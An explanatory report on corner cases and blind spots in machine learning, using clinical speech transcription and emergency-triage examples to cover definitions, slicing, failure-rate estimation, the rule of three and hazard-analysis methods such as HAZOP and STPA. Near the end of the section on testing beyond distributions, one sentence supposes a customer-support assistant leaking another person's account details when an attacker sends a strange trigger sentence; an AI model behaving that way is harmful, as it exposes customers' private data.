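# Corner cases and blind spots in machine learning systems: telling rare failures from common ones and finding both before launch

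## What corner cases and blind spots are

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A *corner case* for such a system is a rare input, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, on which a failure would matter. A *blind spot* is a recognisable group of inputs, common in use, on which the system fails systematically but its makers' tests do not detect the failures.

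A speech-to-text service in a doctor's office can have both corner cases and blind spots. The service transcribes what the doctor and patient say, and a second program turns the transcript into a clinical note. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed background noise into recordings of 272 simulated consultations and compared the results with those from the clean versions. In one consultation, a patient complains of a dull ache in the right ankle. The transcript of the noisy version also contains the words "I take Metformin", although the patient never mentioned this diabetes drug. This error is a corner case because noise would rarely produce a drug name in a quiet consulting room, but a doctor who trusted the note could act on a disease the patient does not have.

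Now suppose that the same service often mishears a particular accent, and that one patient in ten speaks with it. These recordings are ordinary and the failures happen every day, but the developers may not know about them because few speakers in their test recordings had that accent. This is a blind spot. Accents are a realistic concern. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites Koenecke and colleagues, who argue that transcription errors disproportionately affect people with non-native accents and people with speech or language disorders.

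### What an average hides

Developers usually split their examples into *training data*, which the model learns from, and *test data*, which they hold back until training ends. They then run the model on the test data and count the correct answers, which normally gives one number, the *average accuracy*. Testing before launch can include much more, but this count is the standard part. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that the test data often come from the same source as the training data. When they do, the average accuracy measures how well the model has learned that source, and it doesn't guarantee how well the model will perform in live use.

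Rostamzadeh and colleagues also object to averaging because it gives every example, context and type of error the same weight. A driving system that misidentifies a can on the street loses as many points as one that misidentifies a pedestrian. A model with 99% accuracy can therefore have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

Speech researchers measure average performance with the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words actually spoken. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) reports that medical terms make up only 2.70% of the words in PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock doctor's consultations. A service that replaced every one of those terms with a wrong word and got everything else right would have an error rate of 2.7%, which looks excellent. Real models show a less extreme version of this problem. On a second set, of accented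 English with real drug names, a small version of OpenAI's Whisper model had an error rate of 23.0% overall and 30.8% on medical terms.

In a test by Jiang and colleagues, steady background noise, like that from ventilation or office equipment, raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points. Most developers would ignore a change that small, but the share of unsafe clinical notes nearly doubled, from 13.60%. Losing a single word, such as "don't", can reverse the meaning of a patient's answer. The exact shares deserve some caution because a language model did the grading, though it used reference facts that physicians had checked.

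Developers look for failures that an average hides by cutting the test data into *slices*, subsets that share a describable feature, such as recordings from one clinic or images taken at night. A group's *prevalence* is its share of live inputs. Suppose the service gets 97% of words right for most patients but 77% for patients with the accent, who supply a tenth of the speech. Its accuracy in live use is then 95.0%. If the accent makes up only a hundredth of the test data, the test result is 96.8%. That small gap is unlikely to alarm anyone, even though one patient in ten gets a transcript with almost a quarter of the words wrong. A developer can find the problem by computing accuracy for that slice separately, provided that somebody thought of the slice and the test data contain enough recordings of the accent.

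Slicing helps much less with rare combinations. If a dangerous combination of noise and drug name occurs once in 100,000 recordings, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A service that handles a million recordings a year will receive about ten.

### Rival meanings of "corner case"

Software engineers distinguish corner cases from *edge cases* by the number of parameters needed to trigger the problem. In the usage Kalisvaart (2021) presented in *Introducing Edge Cases* at a workshop on automated driving, an edge case needs only one parameter and a corner case needs several together. He adds that many other definitions exist.

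Safety engineers who work on self-driving cars distinguish edge cases from corner cases differently. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design work before a vehicle can deal with it safely. It defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination might be rare. Koopman also posted these definitions on his blog, on the same page as Safe Autonomy's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019).

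Neither category contains the other. If the car handles the icy road and the low sun without special work, the situation is a corner case but not an edge case. A light haze that blinds the car's perception software is an edge case but not a corner case, since a human driver would barely notice it. Under the definition of an edge case, a situation stops being one once a team has identified it and designed for it, an odd consequence that the three engineers accept.

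*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a later essay by Koopman, widens the term to include anything that the training data under-represent, even if it is common on the road. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, even though yellow raincoats and safety vests are common. The training data had apparently left out rain and construction zones. Koopman insists on the wider definition because companies, he complains, use "edge case" in public relations to dismiss embarrassing incidents as too rare to matter. His definition blocks that excuse, but it also means that calling something an edge case no longer indicates how often it will occur.

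Surveys mostly no longer distinguish edge cases from corner cases. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition from Vater and colleagues under which an edge case may be new rather than rare, as electric scooters were when they first appeared on city streets. It reviews studies of edge cases and corner cases together because many researchers use the terms interchangeably.

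Among machine learning researchers, definitions of a corner case fall into four groups:

- **Wrong behaviour.** A corner case is whatever the model gets wrong. *Toward detecting and addressing corner cases*, a paper on software that outlines structures in medical scans, applies the term to any case with an erroneous outline.
- **Relevance.** The input has to matter for the task. For Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a corner case needs a relevant object, in a relevant location, that the driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image fails this test, because it has no bearing on the driving.
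- **Novelty.** The input differs from what the model has learned from. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) places corner cases in the low-density regions of the training distribution, that is, among kinds of input of which the training data hold few examples.
- **Information gain.** A corner case is an example that would help the model most if developers added it to the training data. Such an example need not be rare at all.

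These groups of definitions give very different results for the accent. Under the first, every misheard recording is a corner case, even if there are thousands a week. Under the second, a misheard recording is a corner case only if the words matter to the patient's care. Under the third, the answer depends on how many speakers with the accent are in the training data, and under the fourth, on whether adding more would improve the model. By Kane and colleagues' definition, the accent is not a corner case because it involves no combination. Bolte and colleagues noted in 2019 that there was no universally accepted definition, and none has emerged since.

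### Rival meanings of "blind spot"

"Blind spot" has fewer definitions, but they differ in kind. Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, use the term for a group of inputs. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which the model performs significantly worse than on the rest. One of its examples is skin cancer models that rely on the ink marks dermatologists draw beside a lesion, and so perform differently on images with and without ink. A model can have a blind spot like this even if its average performance is high. The definition does not depend on how common the group is.

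A second literature starts from the model's confidence. Many models score each answer for how likely it is to be right, and a wrong answer with a high score is a *confident error*, or unknown unknown. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained only on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly in those pictures, so the model may learn only colour, in which case it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Such errors are hard to find because a common way to improve a model is to have people check the answers with the lowest scores, which misses them.

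The group and the confident error often coincide. Lakkaraju and colleagues build their search method on the assumption that confident errors with a systematic cause sit close together, as the white dogs do. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) combines the two senses, describing blind spots as the clusters that confident errors form. But either can occur without the other. A speech model may do badly on an accent and give all of those transcripts low confidence scores. The accent is then a blind spot in Plumb and colleagues' sense, even though none of the errors is confident. The model may also make one confident error that resembles no other, so it belongs to no group.

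The AI Blindspot project, which the MIT Media Lab hosts online, uses the word in a third way, for oversights in a team's workflow that can lead to harm, such as collecting data that do not represent the communities a system will affect. The other two usages describe a model's errors, such as mishearing an accent, while this one describes a team's oversights, which may well cause those errors.

### Frequency and visibility

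This report uses "corner case" and "blind spot" as defined at the outset, and "edge case" only where an author's own usage requires it. Some of the literature draws the distinction differently. Under the definition by Plumb and colleagues, a rare group of inputs on which a model does badly is also a blind spot. Reserving the term for common groups is useful because a team can find a common failing group by sampling real inputs and looking at the right slice, whereas a random sample of practical size will usually contain no instance of a rare combination.

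How often a failure occurs is not enough to tell whether it is a corner case or a blind spot, because a failure is a blind spot only if the tests also miss it. Tests can catch or miss both rare and common failures.

| | The tests reveal the failure | The tests miss the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Common in use | A known defect: the service hears a patient's "no" as "now" | A blind spot: the service mishears an accent that one patient in ten speaks and the test recordings lack |
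| Rare in use | A corner case that testers have found: noise puts "I take Metformin" into a transcript | A corner case still hidden: a seldom-prescribed drug, spoken while an alarm sounds, which no test recording contains |

The "no" and "now" example comes from *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a voice system for patients. One-word replies are frequent in such calls and easy to mishear. The system's developers reported an error rate of 2.4% on these replies, and 0.2% after they added a second model that checks each one against the rest of the conversation. The failure was common and it mattered, but it was not a blind spot once the developers had measured it.

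Whether a test reveals a failure depends on how it is scored as well as on which recordings it includes. *WER is Unaware* (2025) describes a speech system that transcribed "not throat" as "not so", losing a patient's denial of a symptom during an assessment of breathing difficulties. Clinicians rated the error as significant, but many standard metrics did not detect the distortion, even though the recording was in the test set. In another recording, the system wrote "sitting" instead of "feeling", which gave an error rate of 33% but did no clinical harm. A team that reads only the scores would try to fix the harmless error instead of the significant one.

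A failure can also change rows while the software stays the same. When Jiang and colleagues mixed other people's speech into the consultations, the share of unsafe notes rose to 66.91% even at the mildest of three levels. Their experiment does not measure how often clinics have such background speech. It may be rare in a private consulting room, which would make the invented Metformin a corner case there. In a crowded emergency department, people talk over one another all day, so the same fault would be common.

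## How to tell a rare failure from a common one

A single failure is not enough to tell how often similar failures will occur. The formal definitions of corner cases and blind spots help little, because they describe how badly a model performs on an input or group of inputs and mostly leave out how often such inputs occur.

### Definitions that leave out frequency

One mathematical definition of a corner case starts from *loss*, a number that rises with how wrong an answer is, and weights it by how much the input matters. Suppose that a speech-to-text service receives a recording x. Write y for the words the speaker said and ŷ for the transcript. The recording is a corner case if

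min over ŷ of Σ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) > τ

The sum Σ runs over everything the speaker could have said. The other symbols have these meanings:

- p(y | x) is the probability that the speaker said y, given the recording.
- l(y, ŷ) is the loss from writing ŷ when the speaker said y.
- w(x, y, c) is the weight for relevance, and c is the context, such as whether the passage concerns a dose.
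- "min over ŷ" selects the transcript with the lowest total, so the left-hand side is the weighted loss that remains after the best possible guess.
- τ is a threshold that the developers choose.

A noisy recording might leave a 90% chance that a doctor said "fifteen" and a 10% chance that she said "fifty". If a wrong number has a loss of 1, the best guess is "fifteen", with an expected loss of 0.1. Multiplying by the weight gives a weighted loss of 0.1 if the number is part of a street address (weight 1) and 10 if it is a dose in milligrams (weight 100). With the threshold τ set to 1, only the dose is a corner case.

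The formula includes the probability of y given x but not the probability of x, so the garbled dose is a corner case however often such recordings arrive. Nobody knows the true p(y | x) for a live recording, so a team has to substitute the model's own estimate. The definition then misses confident errors. For example, if the model is 99.9% sure of the wrong dose, the formula gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the recording is classed as ordinary.

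Plumb and colleagues write their definition of a blind spot as a comparison between two sets of images. Let f be the image classifier, D a set of labelled images and Ψ a part of D whose members share a concept. Then Ψ is a blind spot if

performance(f, Ψ) ≪ performance(f, D \ Ψ)

where D \ Ψ means all the images in D outside Ψ, and ≪ means "much less than". Performance can be any suitable measure, such as recall, the share of the images containing an object in which the classifier finds it. The formula sets no minimum for the gap or for the size of Ψ.

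PlaneSpot, a search tool from Plumb and colleagues, ranks suspected blind spots by multiplying the error rate in each group of images by the number of errors. A group of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and a group of 400 images with 80 errors scores 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the larger group ranks first despite its lower error rate. But the counts come from the dataset, which may have a very different mix of images from live use.

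*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* does use a frequency, though again not the frequency in live use. Let P be the distribution of inputs and labels in the training data. A new input x with label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data contain almost nothing like it. The paper distinguishes two types:

- In a *semantic* corner case, something new appears in an otherwise familiar scene. P(y) ≈ 0 and P is also near zero for the affected part of the input, but P(x) > 0 for the input as a whole.
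- In a *covariate* corner case, the whole input looks unfamiliar but its content is known, so P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) > 0.

The paper's example is a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without airplanes or bad weather. For this model, an airplane on the road would be a semantic corner case, and fog would be a covariate one. For a speech service, a semantic corner case might be the name of a drug released after training, and a covariate one might be everyday words spoken under a helicopter.

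Under this definition, an input stops being a corner case once the developers add examples of it to the training data. That makes the label easy to check, but a few added examples may not stop the model from failing. The authors prefer their definition to the relevance-weighted one because they consider relevance weights ambiguous, and two teams could indeed choose different weights for the same dose. But without weights, a new brand of biscuit and a new drug count equally as corner cases.

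The paper also criticises an earlier taxonomy that lists traffic jams as anomalies, even though BMW and Daimler had systems on the road that drove cars only in traffic jams. A definition based on training data can also wrongly class an accent as an anomaly when thousands of patients speak with it every day.

### Share, failure rate and harm

To compare a rare failure with a common one, a team needs a quantity that none of these definitions supplies:

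expected harm per request = share of live inputs × failure rate within the group × harm per failure

The first two factors come from software reliability engineering. Engineers describe how a program is used with an *operational profile*, the probability of each kind of input in live use. They calculate the probability that the next request fails by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this method to language models. The third factor is separate because equally frequent failures can do very different amounts of damage.

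Suppose a speech service transcribes a million recordings a day for many hospitals. Speakers with a particular accent supply 8% of the recordings, and the service makes an important error in 30% of theirs, compared with 3% of everyone else's. The service also has a rare fault, which occurs once in 200,000 recordings. When a doctor names a certain rarely prescribed drug while an alarm is sounding, the service always writes down a different drug. The developers tested the service on 10,000 recordings, only 0.5% of which were from speakers with the accent.

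| | The accent | The drug and the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of live recordings | 8% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Failure rate within the group | 30% | 100% |
| Failures a day | 24,000 | 5 |
| Expected number in the test set | 50 | 0.05 |

The test gives an error rate of 3.1%, but the rate in live use is 5.2%. If the test set had contained no speakers with the accent, the expected rate would have been 3.0%. A random test of this size can easily be off by 0.3 percentage points, so the overall score doesn't reveal the accent problem. Computing the error rate separately for recordings with the accent would reveal it. About 15 of the 50 would contain an important error, which points to a true rate between 19% and 44%, far above 3%.

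Slicing the test set will probably not reveal the fault with the drug and the alarm, because the set has only about a 5% chance of containing even one example. The developers would need about 600,000 random recordings for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The accent causes 4,800 times as many failures as the rare fault, so the two do equal harm if one wrong drug is 4,800 times as bad as one accent error. If a doctor notices each accent error and takes a minute to correct it, the corrections take up 400 hours of doctors' time a day. To do equal harm, each wrong drug would have to be as bad as the loss of 80 of those hours. A wrong drug that puts a patient in hospital could easily be worse than that, but one that the pharmacist catches within five minutes would not be.

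Estimates of harm per failure have to account for the chance that somebody notices the error in time. A garbled sentence in a clinical note is easy to notice, but the name of a real drug looks plausible even when it's the wrong one. Developers will rarely know the chance of detection to better than an order of magnitude, but a rough estimate can be enough to compare two failures if their frequencies differ by a factor of thousands and their harms by a factor of ten.

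Counting distinct faults is a poor substitute for this calculation. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use, on average. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

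The error rate also depends on who uses the system. The service's error rate is 11.1% at a hospital where 30% of the recordings have the accent, and 3.3% at one where 1% do. Zhao gives a real example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user can expect about 87% correct answers if nine in ten of their questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, but about 59% if the proportions are reversed. Zhao notes that the mixes of tasks in that evaluation were illustrative, since nobody had measured what real users ask.

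### The rule of three

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained how to calculate this limit to surgeons, some of whom were reporting new operations with no deaths. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can only claim that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

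The 3 in the 3/n rule comes from the chance that n independent tests all succeed, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if the true failure rate is r. This chance falls to 5% when r is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. At any rate above 3/n, it is less than 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the approximation as very accurate for large n. At n = 30, the rule gives a limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

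The rule works for one kind of failure at a time, even if the test found other kinds. Suppose none of the 10,000 test recordings produced a wrong drug. The rate of wrong drugs is then probably below 0.03%, but at a million recordings a day, that still allows up to 300 wrong drugs daily. To support a claim of no more than five a day, the developers would need 600,000 recordings without a wrong drug. This matches the earlier figure because both calculations allow a 5% chance of missing the fault entirely.

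Less demanding claims need far fewer tests. In Zhao's hypothetical acceptance rule for a customer-support assistant, the 95% upper limit on severe failures, such as disclosing private account information, must be below 2.5% of conversations. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without a severe failure would be enough. With one severe failure, the assistant would need about 190 conversations in total to pass.

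These figures all assume that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of inputs as live use, and that the scoring detects every failure. Running a larger number of random tests will catch rarer failures, but it can't make up for the error if any of these assumptions is false.

Recordings are not independent when they share a cause of error. If the 10,000 recordings came from 200 speakers, and the speaker's voice alone decided whether the service failed, the test would contain only 200 independent results. The limit would be 1.5% instead of 0.03%. Real recordings from one speaker are unlikely to be that alike, but Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can hold much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

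A test set with the wrong mix gives the wrong error rate, however large it is. If the developers collected a million recordings from their old source, in which 0.5% of speakers have the accent, the measured error rate would still be 3.1%. The margin of error would shrink to about 0.03 percentage points, so they would be even more certain of a figure far below the true 5.2%. If the source contained no speakers with the accent, its recordings could never reveal the problem, and the developers would have to find recordings elsewhere.

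Inadequate scoring has the same effect. A set of 600,000 random recordings would contain about three examples of the drug and the alarm. If the scorer only counts wrong words, each example adds one error to a long list, and nobody learns that a patient would have received the wrong drug. The developers need a check that compares the drug names, because doubling the number of recordings would not help.

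### Diagnosing a single failure

Suppose a doctor with the accent complains that the service transcribed "clobazam" as "clonazepam", the name of another epilepsy drug. An alarm was sounding when she spoke. The error could come from the accent, the alarm, the similar names or a combination of these. The developers can find out which in five steps.

1. Vary the failure. The developers record the same sentence without the alarm, then with a speaker who does not have the accent, then with a different drug, changing one condition at a time. They should also run each recording several times if the model's output varies from run to run. With a text model, they should also change the layout and wording of the request. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to the format of a prompt that left its meaning intact moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model,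 by up to 76 percentage points. A failure that appears in only one format may be much rarer than it looks, and a success in one format proves little about the others.

2. Describe the group of inputs on which the failure recurs. The description has to be clear enough for a colleague to sort new recordings by it. It should also be as wide as the problem. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model does badly on all zebras, but a search reports only "zebras with people". A team that accepted the narrower description would underestimate how many inputs the fault affects. If the description is too wide, say "all non-native speakers", easy recordings dilute the failure rate and the problem looks mild.

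3. Measure the failure rate on fresh examples. The recordings that led the team to the group are useless for this purpose, because the team noticed them for being wrong. Complaints have this bias, and so do automatic tools that search for errors. Fresh examples are recordings that fit the description and that nobody has selected by their outcome. If 30 of 100 such recordings fail, the true rate is probably between 22% and 40%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

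4. Estimate the group's share of live use. The usual source is a log of past requests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides all requests into K groups that do not overlap and describes live use by a list of K shares, which it estimates by counting how many requests in the log fall into each group. When the log is short, the method gives a range for each share instead of a single number. If a group does not appear in the log at all, the rule of three gives a limit on its share. The count can still be too low if people in the group have given up on the service and no longer appear in the log.

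5. Ask whether the existing tests would have caught the failure. They may have missed it because the test set contains no such inputs, because nobody computed the result for that slice, or because the scoring accepts the wrong answer. Each cause requires a different repair: new recordings, a new slice or a new check.

The answers show what kind of failure the doctor found. If the service gets drug names wrong for speakers with the accent even in a silent room, and the tests did not show this, the service has a blind spot. If the error occurs only with both the alarm and this drug, it is a corner case, provided that the combination is rare.

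Teams can easily misjudge how often two conditions occur together, because multiplying their separate shares is only correct if the conditions are independent. Suppose a system transcribes a million recordings a day, an alarm sounds in one recording in 50, and doctors name a particular drug in one in 4,000. Multiplying gives one recording in 200,000, or five a day. But if doctors prescribe the drug mainly in intensive care, where an alarm sounds in every second recording, the combination occurs in about one recording in 8,000, or 125 a day. Developers should count the combination itself in the log whenever they can. This takes less work than testing, since they only have to find the recordings and need not check the transcripts.

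### Testing beyond distributions

Steps three and four both require knowing the distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs arrive and how often. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argued in 2021 that machine learning researchers rely on distributions too much, and that scoring a model against a reference distribution discourages developers from looking for corner cases. They made the same criticism of much of the work on fairness and robustness, which tests models on new kinds of data but still estimates how likely the model is to make an error on some reference dataset.

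The speech service shows how this discouragement could arise. A developer who fully fixed the fault with the drug and the alarm would lower the expected error rate by 0.0005 percentage points. No test of practical size could detect that improvement, so a manager who judged developers by the score would see no benefit from the work. Even fixing the accent problem would move the test score only from 3.1% to 3.0%, although it would cut the live error rate from 5.2% to 3.0%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not measure how developers respond to these incentives, so the discouragement remains a plausible inference.

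Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that earlier evaluations of language software combined random samples with sentences that testers had written to probe a particular skill, such as understanding the same request in different words. They suggest that testing on held-out data displaced this practice as a side effect of the success of statistical methods in the 1990s. They want machine learning developers to learn from software engineers, who write a test for each way they expect a piece of code to fail. Developers would design tests for the corner cases of their task, rank them by severity, test the model together with the software around it, and publish the results of each test.

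Reliability engineers point out that nobody can state a failure rate without knowing the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. If a service fails on 40% of 500 hand-made corner cases, a hospital still can't predict how many errors to expect next week. The service may be dangerous, or the testers may just have been good at finding hard cases. Zhao compares searching for failures to a driving lesson, in which the instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and assessing reliability to a driving test, in which the examiner follows a fixed protocol to decide whether the learner can drive. The number of mistakes made in a lesson is not a sound basis for estimating a driver's accident rate.

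Software engineers had this debate long before machine learning became common. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares *debug testing*, a deliberate search for faults, with *operational testing*, which uses random inputs from live conditions, by how reliable a program is after its developers have repaired everything they found. In one calculation, a program has one large fault that affects 1% of inputs in live use and five small faults that affect 0.1% each. The total failure rate is 1.5%, and the goal is to reduce it to 1% or less with only six tests. The developers can succeed by finding either the large fault or all five small ones.

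With operational testing, the developers have an 8.7% chance of finding at least one fault and a 5.8% chance of reaching the goal. The debug testers run one test for each fault. They have good intuition about the small faults, so each of those tests has a 50% chance of finding its fault, but their test for the large fault has only a 1% chance. They find at least one fault 97% of the time but reach the goal only 4.1% of the time, because they mostly repair faults that matter little and test only once for the one that matters most. If their intuition about the small faults were perfect, they would reach the goal every time.

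Frankl and colleagues describe this example as somewhat contrived, and they found other cases in which debug testing is clearly better. They conclude that it can uncover faults too rare for operational testing to find but cannot show how reliable the program has become. They also measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, though they say in a footnote that consequences can vary greatly from one fault to another. If one of the small faults could kill a patient and the large one only misplaced commas, the debug testers would have done more useful work even when they missed the goal.

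The reply therefore works only against a version of the 2021 argument that would abandon distributions altogether. Rostamzadeh and colleagues object to a *sole* focus on distributions and accept that testing on shifted data is important. Their point about severity still holds, because a distribution of inputs doesn't show how much harm each failure causes. A developer also doesn't need a distribution to prove that a fault exists. One recording in which the service writes the wrong drug is enough, and if the repair is easy, the developer can make it without knowing how often the fault would occur.

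*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists further reasons why engineers search for faults regardless of frequency. Some engineers believe software should be correct in every context. Sometimes nobody has a precise operational profile, as is normal before launch, when there are no logs. Systems that must be extremely reliable also need testers to find even the rare faults. The rule of three supports this last reason, because random testing for a failure that occurs once in ten million requests would take 30 million tests.

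Testers can use the distribution of inputs even when they are only searching for failures. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) reviews methods that use it to generate realistic test cases for neural networks. All of them were designed to find as many failing inputs as possible, and none to estimate a failure rate. A team can also use one test set to find failures and estimate their rate if it records how it chose the inputs. Suppose the developers of the speech service test 5,000 recordings with the accent and 5,000 without. They would find about 1,650 errors, a rate of 16.5%. This is higher than the rate in live use because half the test recordings have the accent, compared with 8% in live use. Weighting the two error rates by their shares in live use gives the correct figure, 0.08 × 30% + 0.92 × 3% = 5.2%. Zhao points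 out in a footnote that testers can oversample inputs that are likely to fail and then correct for it in the same way.

That correction requires a stable distribution, and an attacker can change the distribution. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mention Meltdown, a security flaw in computer processors, as an example of a rare condition with serious effects. Ordinary programs might never trigger such a flaw by accident, but attackers trigger it on purpose. Similarly, a customer-support assistant might disclose another person's account details only in response to one strange sentence that no honest customer would type. That sentence makes up practically none of the live inputs until somebody discovers it, and that person can then send it a thousand times a day.

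## Structured what-if questioning and the studies that compare its methods

Developers can look for failures before they have test data, logs from live use or even a finished model by gathering people who know the work and asking them what could go wrong. In *structured what-if questioning*, the team applies a fixed list of prompts to each part of the system, so the discussion also covers parts nobody was worried about. Engineers in transport, nuclear power and the armed forces have used such methods for decades. Hospitals adopted them later, and most of the comparisons described here come from hospitals and clinics.

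This section uses one example for all the methods, a model that ranks patients in an emergency department. A nurse enters each patient's age, complaint and vital signs, the model turns them into an urgency score, and a screen lists the waiting patients in order of score. The nurse decides whom to call next.

### How five methods work

The *structured what-if technique* (SWIFT) is the quickest. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes it as structured brainstorming with prompts that a team can adapt to its own problem. A facilitator goes through a map of the process and asks at each step what would happen if something departed from normal practice, for example if the nurse couldn't measure the patient's blood pressure. The group traces the effects through follow-up questions and produces a list of risks ranked by severity.

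In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), the team combines each component, or each piece of information passed between components, with *guide words* such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late" and "other than". *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around unreliable models, applies them to a driverless train. Its obstacle detector might report no obstacle, only part of one, or an obstacle too late. Some pairs make little sense, such as "reverse" with obstacle detection, but an odd pair can also reveal a failure that nobody had considered. The chapter lists further guide words that researchers have proposed for machine learning, including "incomplete" and "perturbed". Teams can apply them to the training data and the monitoring system as well as to the model.

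*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) also works forward from parts to consequences, and adds scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) lists the usual steps. A team from several professions draws a flowchart of a risky process, writes down how each step could fail, with causes and effects, and scores every failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A detectability score of 10 means that the failure is almost impossible to notice in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number*, and recommends changes for the failures with the highest numbers. For the ranking model, one row might be "score too low when the blood pressure is missing", with severity 9, probability 4 and detectability 8, which gives 288. The team can assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and work out what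 happens next, without knowing why the model makes the mistake.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) rests on the idea that an accident can happen even though every component does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps, which would look like this for the emergency department:

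1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of a waiting patient, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an urgent patient low in the queue. It also decides which parts of the system it can control.
2. It draws a control diagram, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The nurse controls the queue, and the ranking is part of the information on which she acts.
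3. It considers how each instruction could be unsafe. The nurse might not call a patient who needs care, call one who should stay under observation, call somebody too late, or stop checking on a patient too soon.
4. It looks for scenarios that would explain the unsafe action. For instance, the nurse may believe that the score already reflects a blood test whose result has not come back. The team then writes a safety requirement: the screen must show which results the score includes.

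In that scenario the model scored the patient correctly on the data it had, and the nurse followed the ranking. A team that examined the model and the nurse separately could easily miss the problem.

A *premortem* takes the least preparation. Collins's *The premortem* summarises the version psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing algorithms for military planners. During the premortem, a previously silent member pointed out that the algorithms would not run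 efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

### A HAZOP table for the ranking model

The table applies four guide words to the model's input, its output and its user. The last column shows whether each question points to a rare failure (a corner case) or to a common one that an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss (a blind spot).

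| Guide word | Part | Question | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Input | What if there is no blood pressure reading because the standard cuff doesn't fit the patient's arm? | Blind spot |
| No | Output | What if the model gives no score because its server restarts just as three ambulances arrive? | Corner case |
| No | User | What if no nurse is watching the screen because all of them are treating a cardiac arrest? | Corner case |
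| More | Input | What if the patient has more complaints than the form has room for? | Blind spot |
| More | Output | What if forty patients from a bus crash all get the top score? | Corner case |
| More | User | What if the nurse trusts the score more than the patient's visible condition? | Blind spot |
| Late | Input | What if the blood results arrive after the model has ranked the patient? | Blind spot |
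| Late | Output | What if the score rises too late for a patient who deteriorates within minutes of a normal reading? | Corner case |
| Late | User | What if the nurse sees a new ranking twenty minutes late? | Either |
| Other than | Input | What if the vital signs belong to somebody other than the patient named, because two people share a name and a date of birth? | Corner case |
| Other than | Output | What if the score measures something other than urgency, such as how quickly staff saw similar patients in the past? | Blind spot |
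| Other than | User | What if somebody other than a trained nurse enters the data on weekend shifts? | Blind spot |

The question about late blood results shows how a blind spot can survive testing. Developers would normally test the model on past patients' records, which already contain the blood results. In live use, the model ranks patients on arrival, before anyone has drawn blood, so it may do much worse than the test suggests on patients whose illness shows mainly in the blood. The team can check this by deleting everything recorded after each patient's arrival and running the test again.

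The last column contains guesses about frequency, which the team can't check with a HAZOP. Only the department's records can show whether the nurse gets late rankings every evening or only during a disaster.

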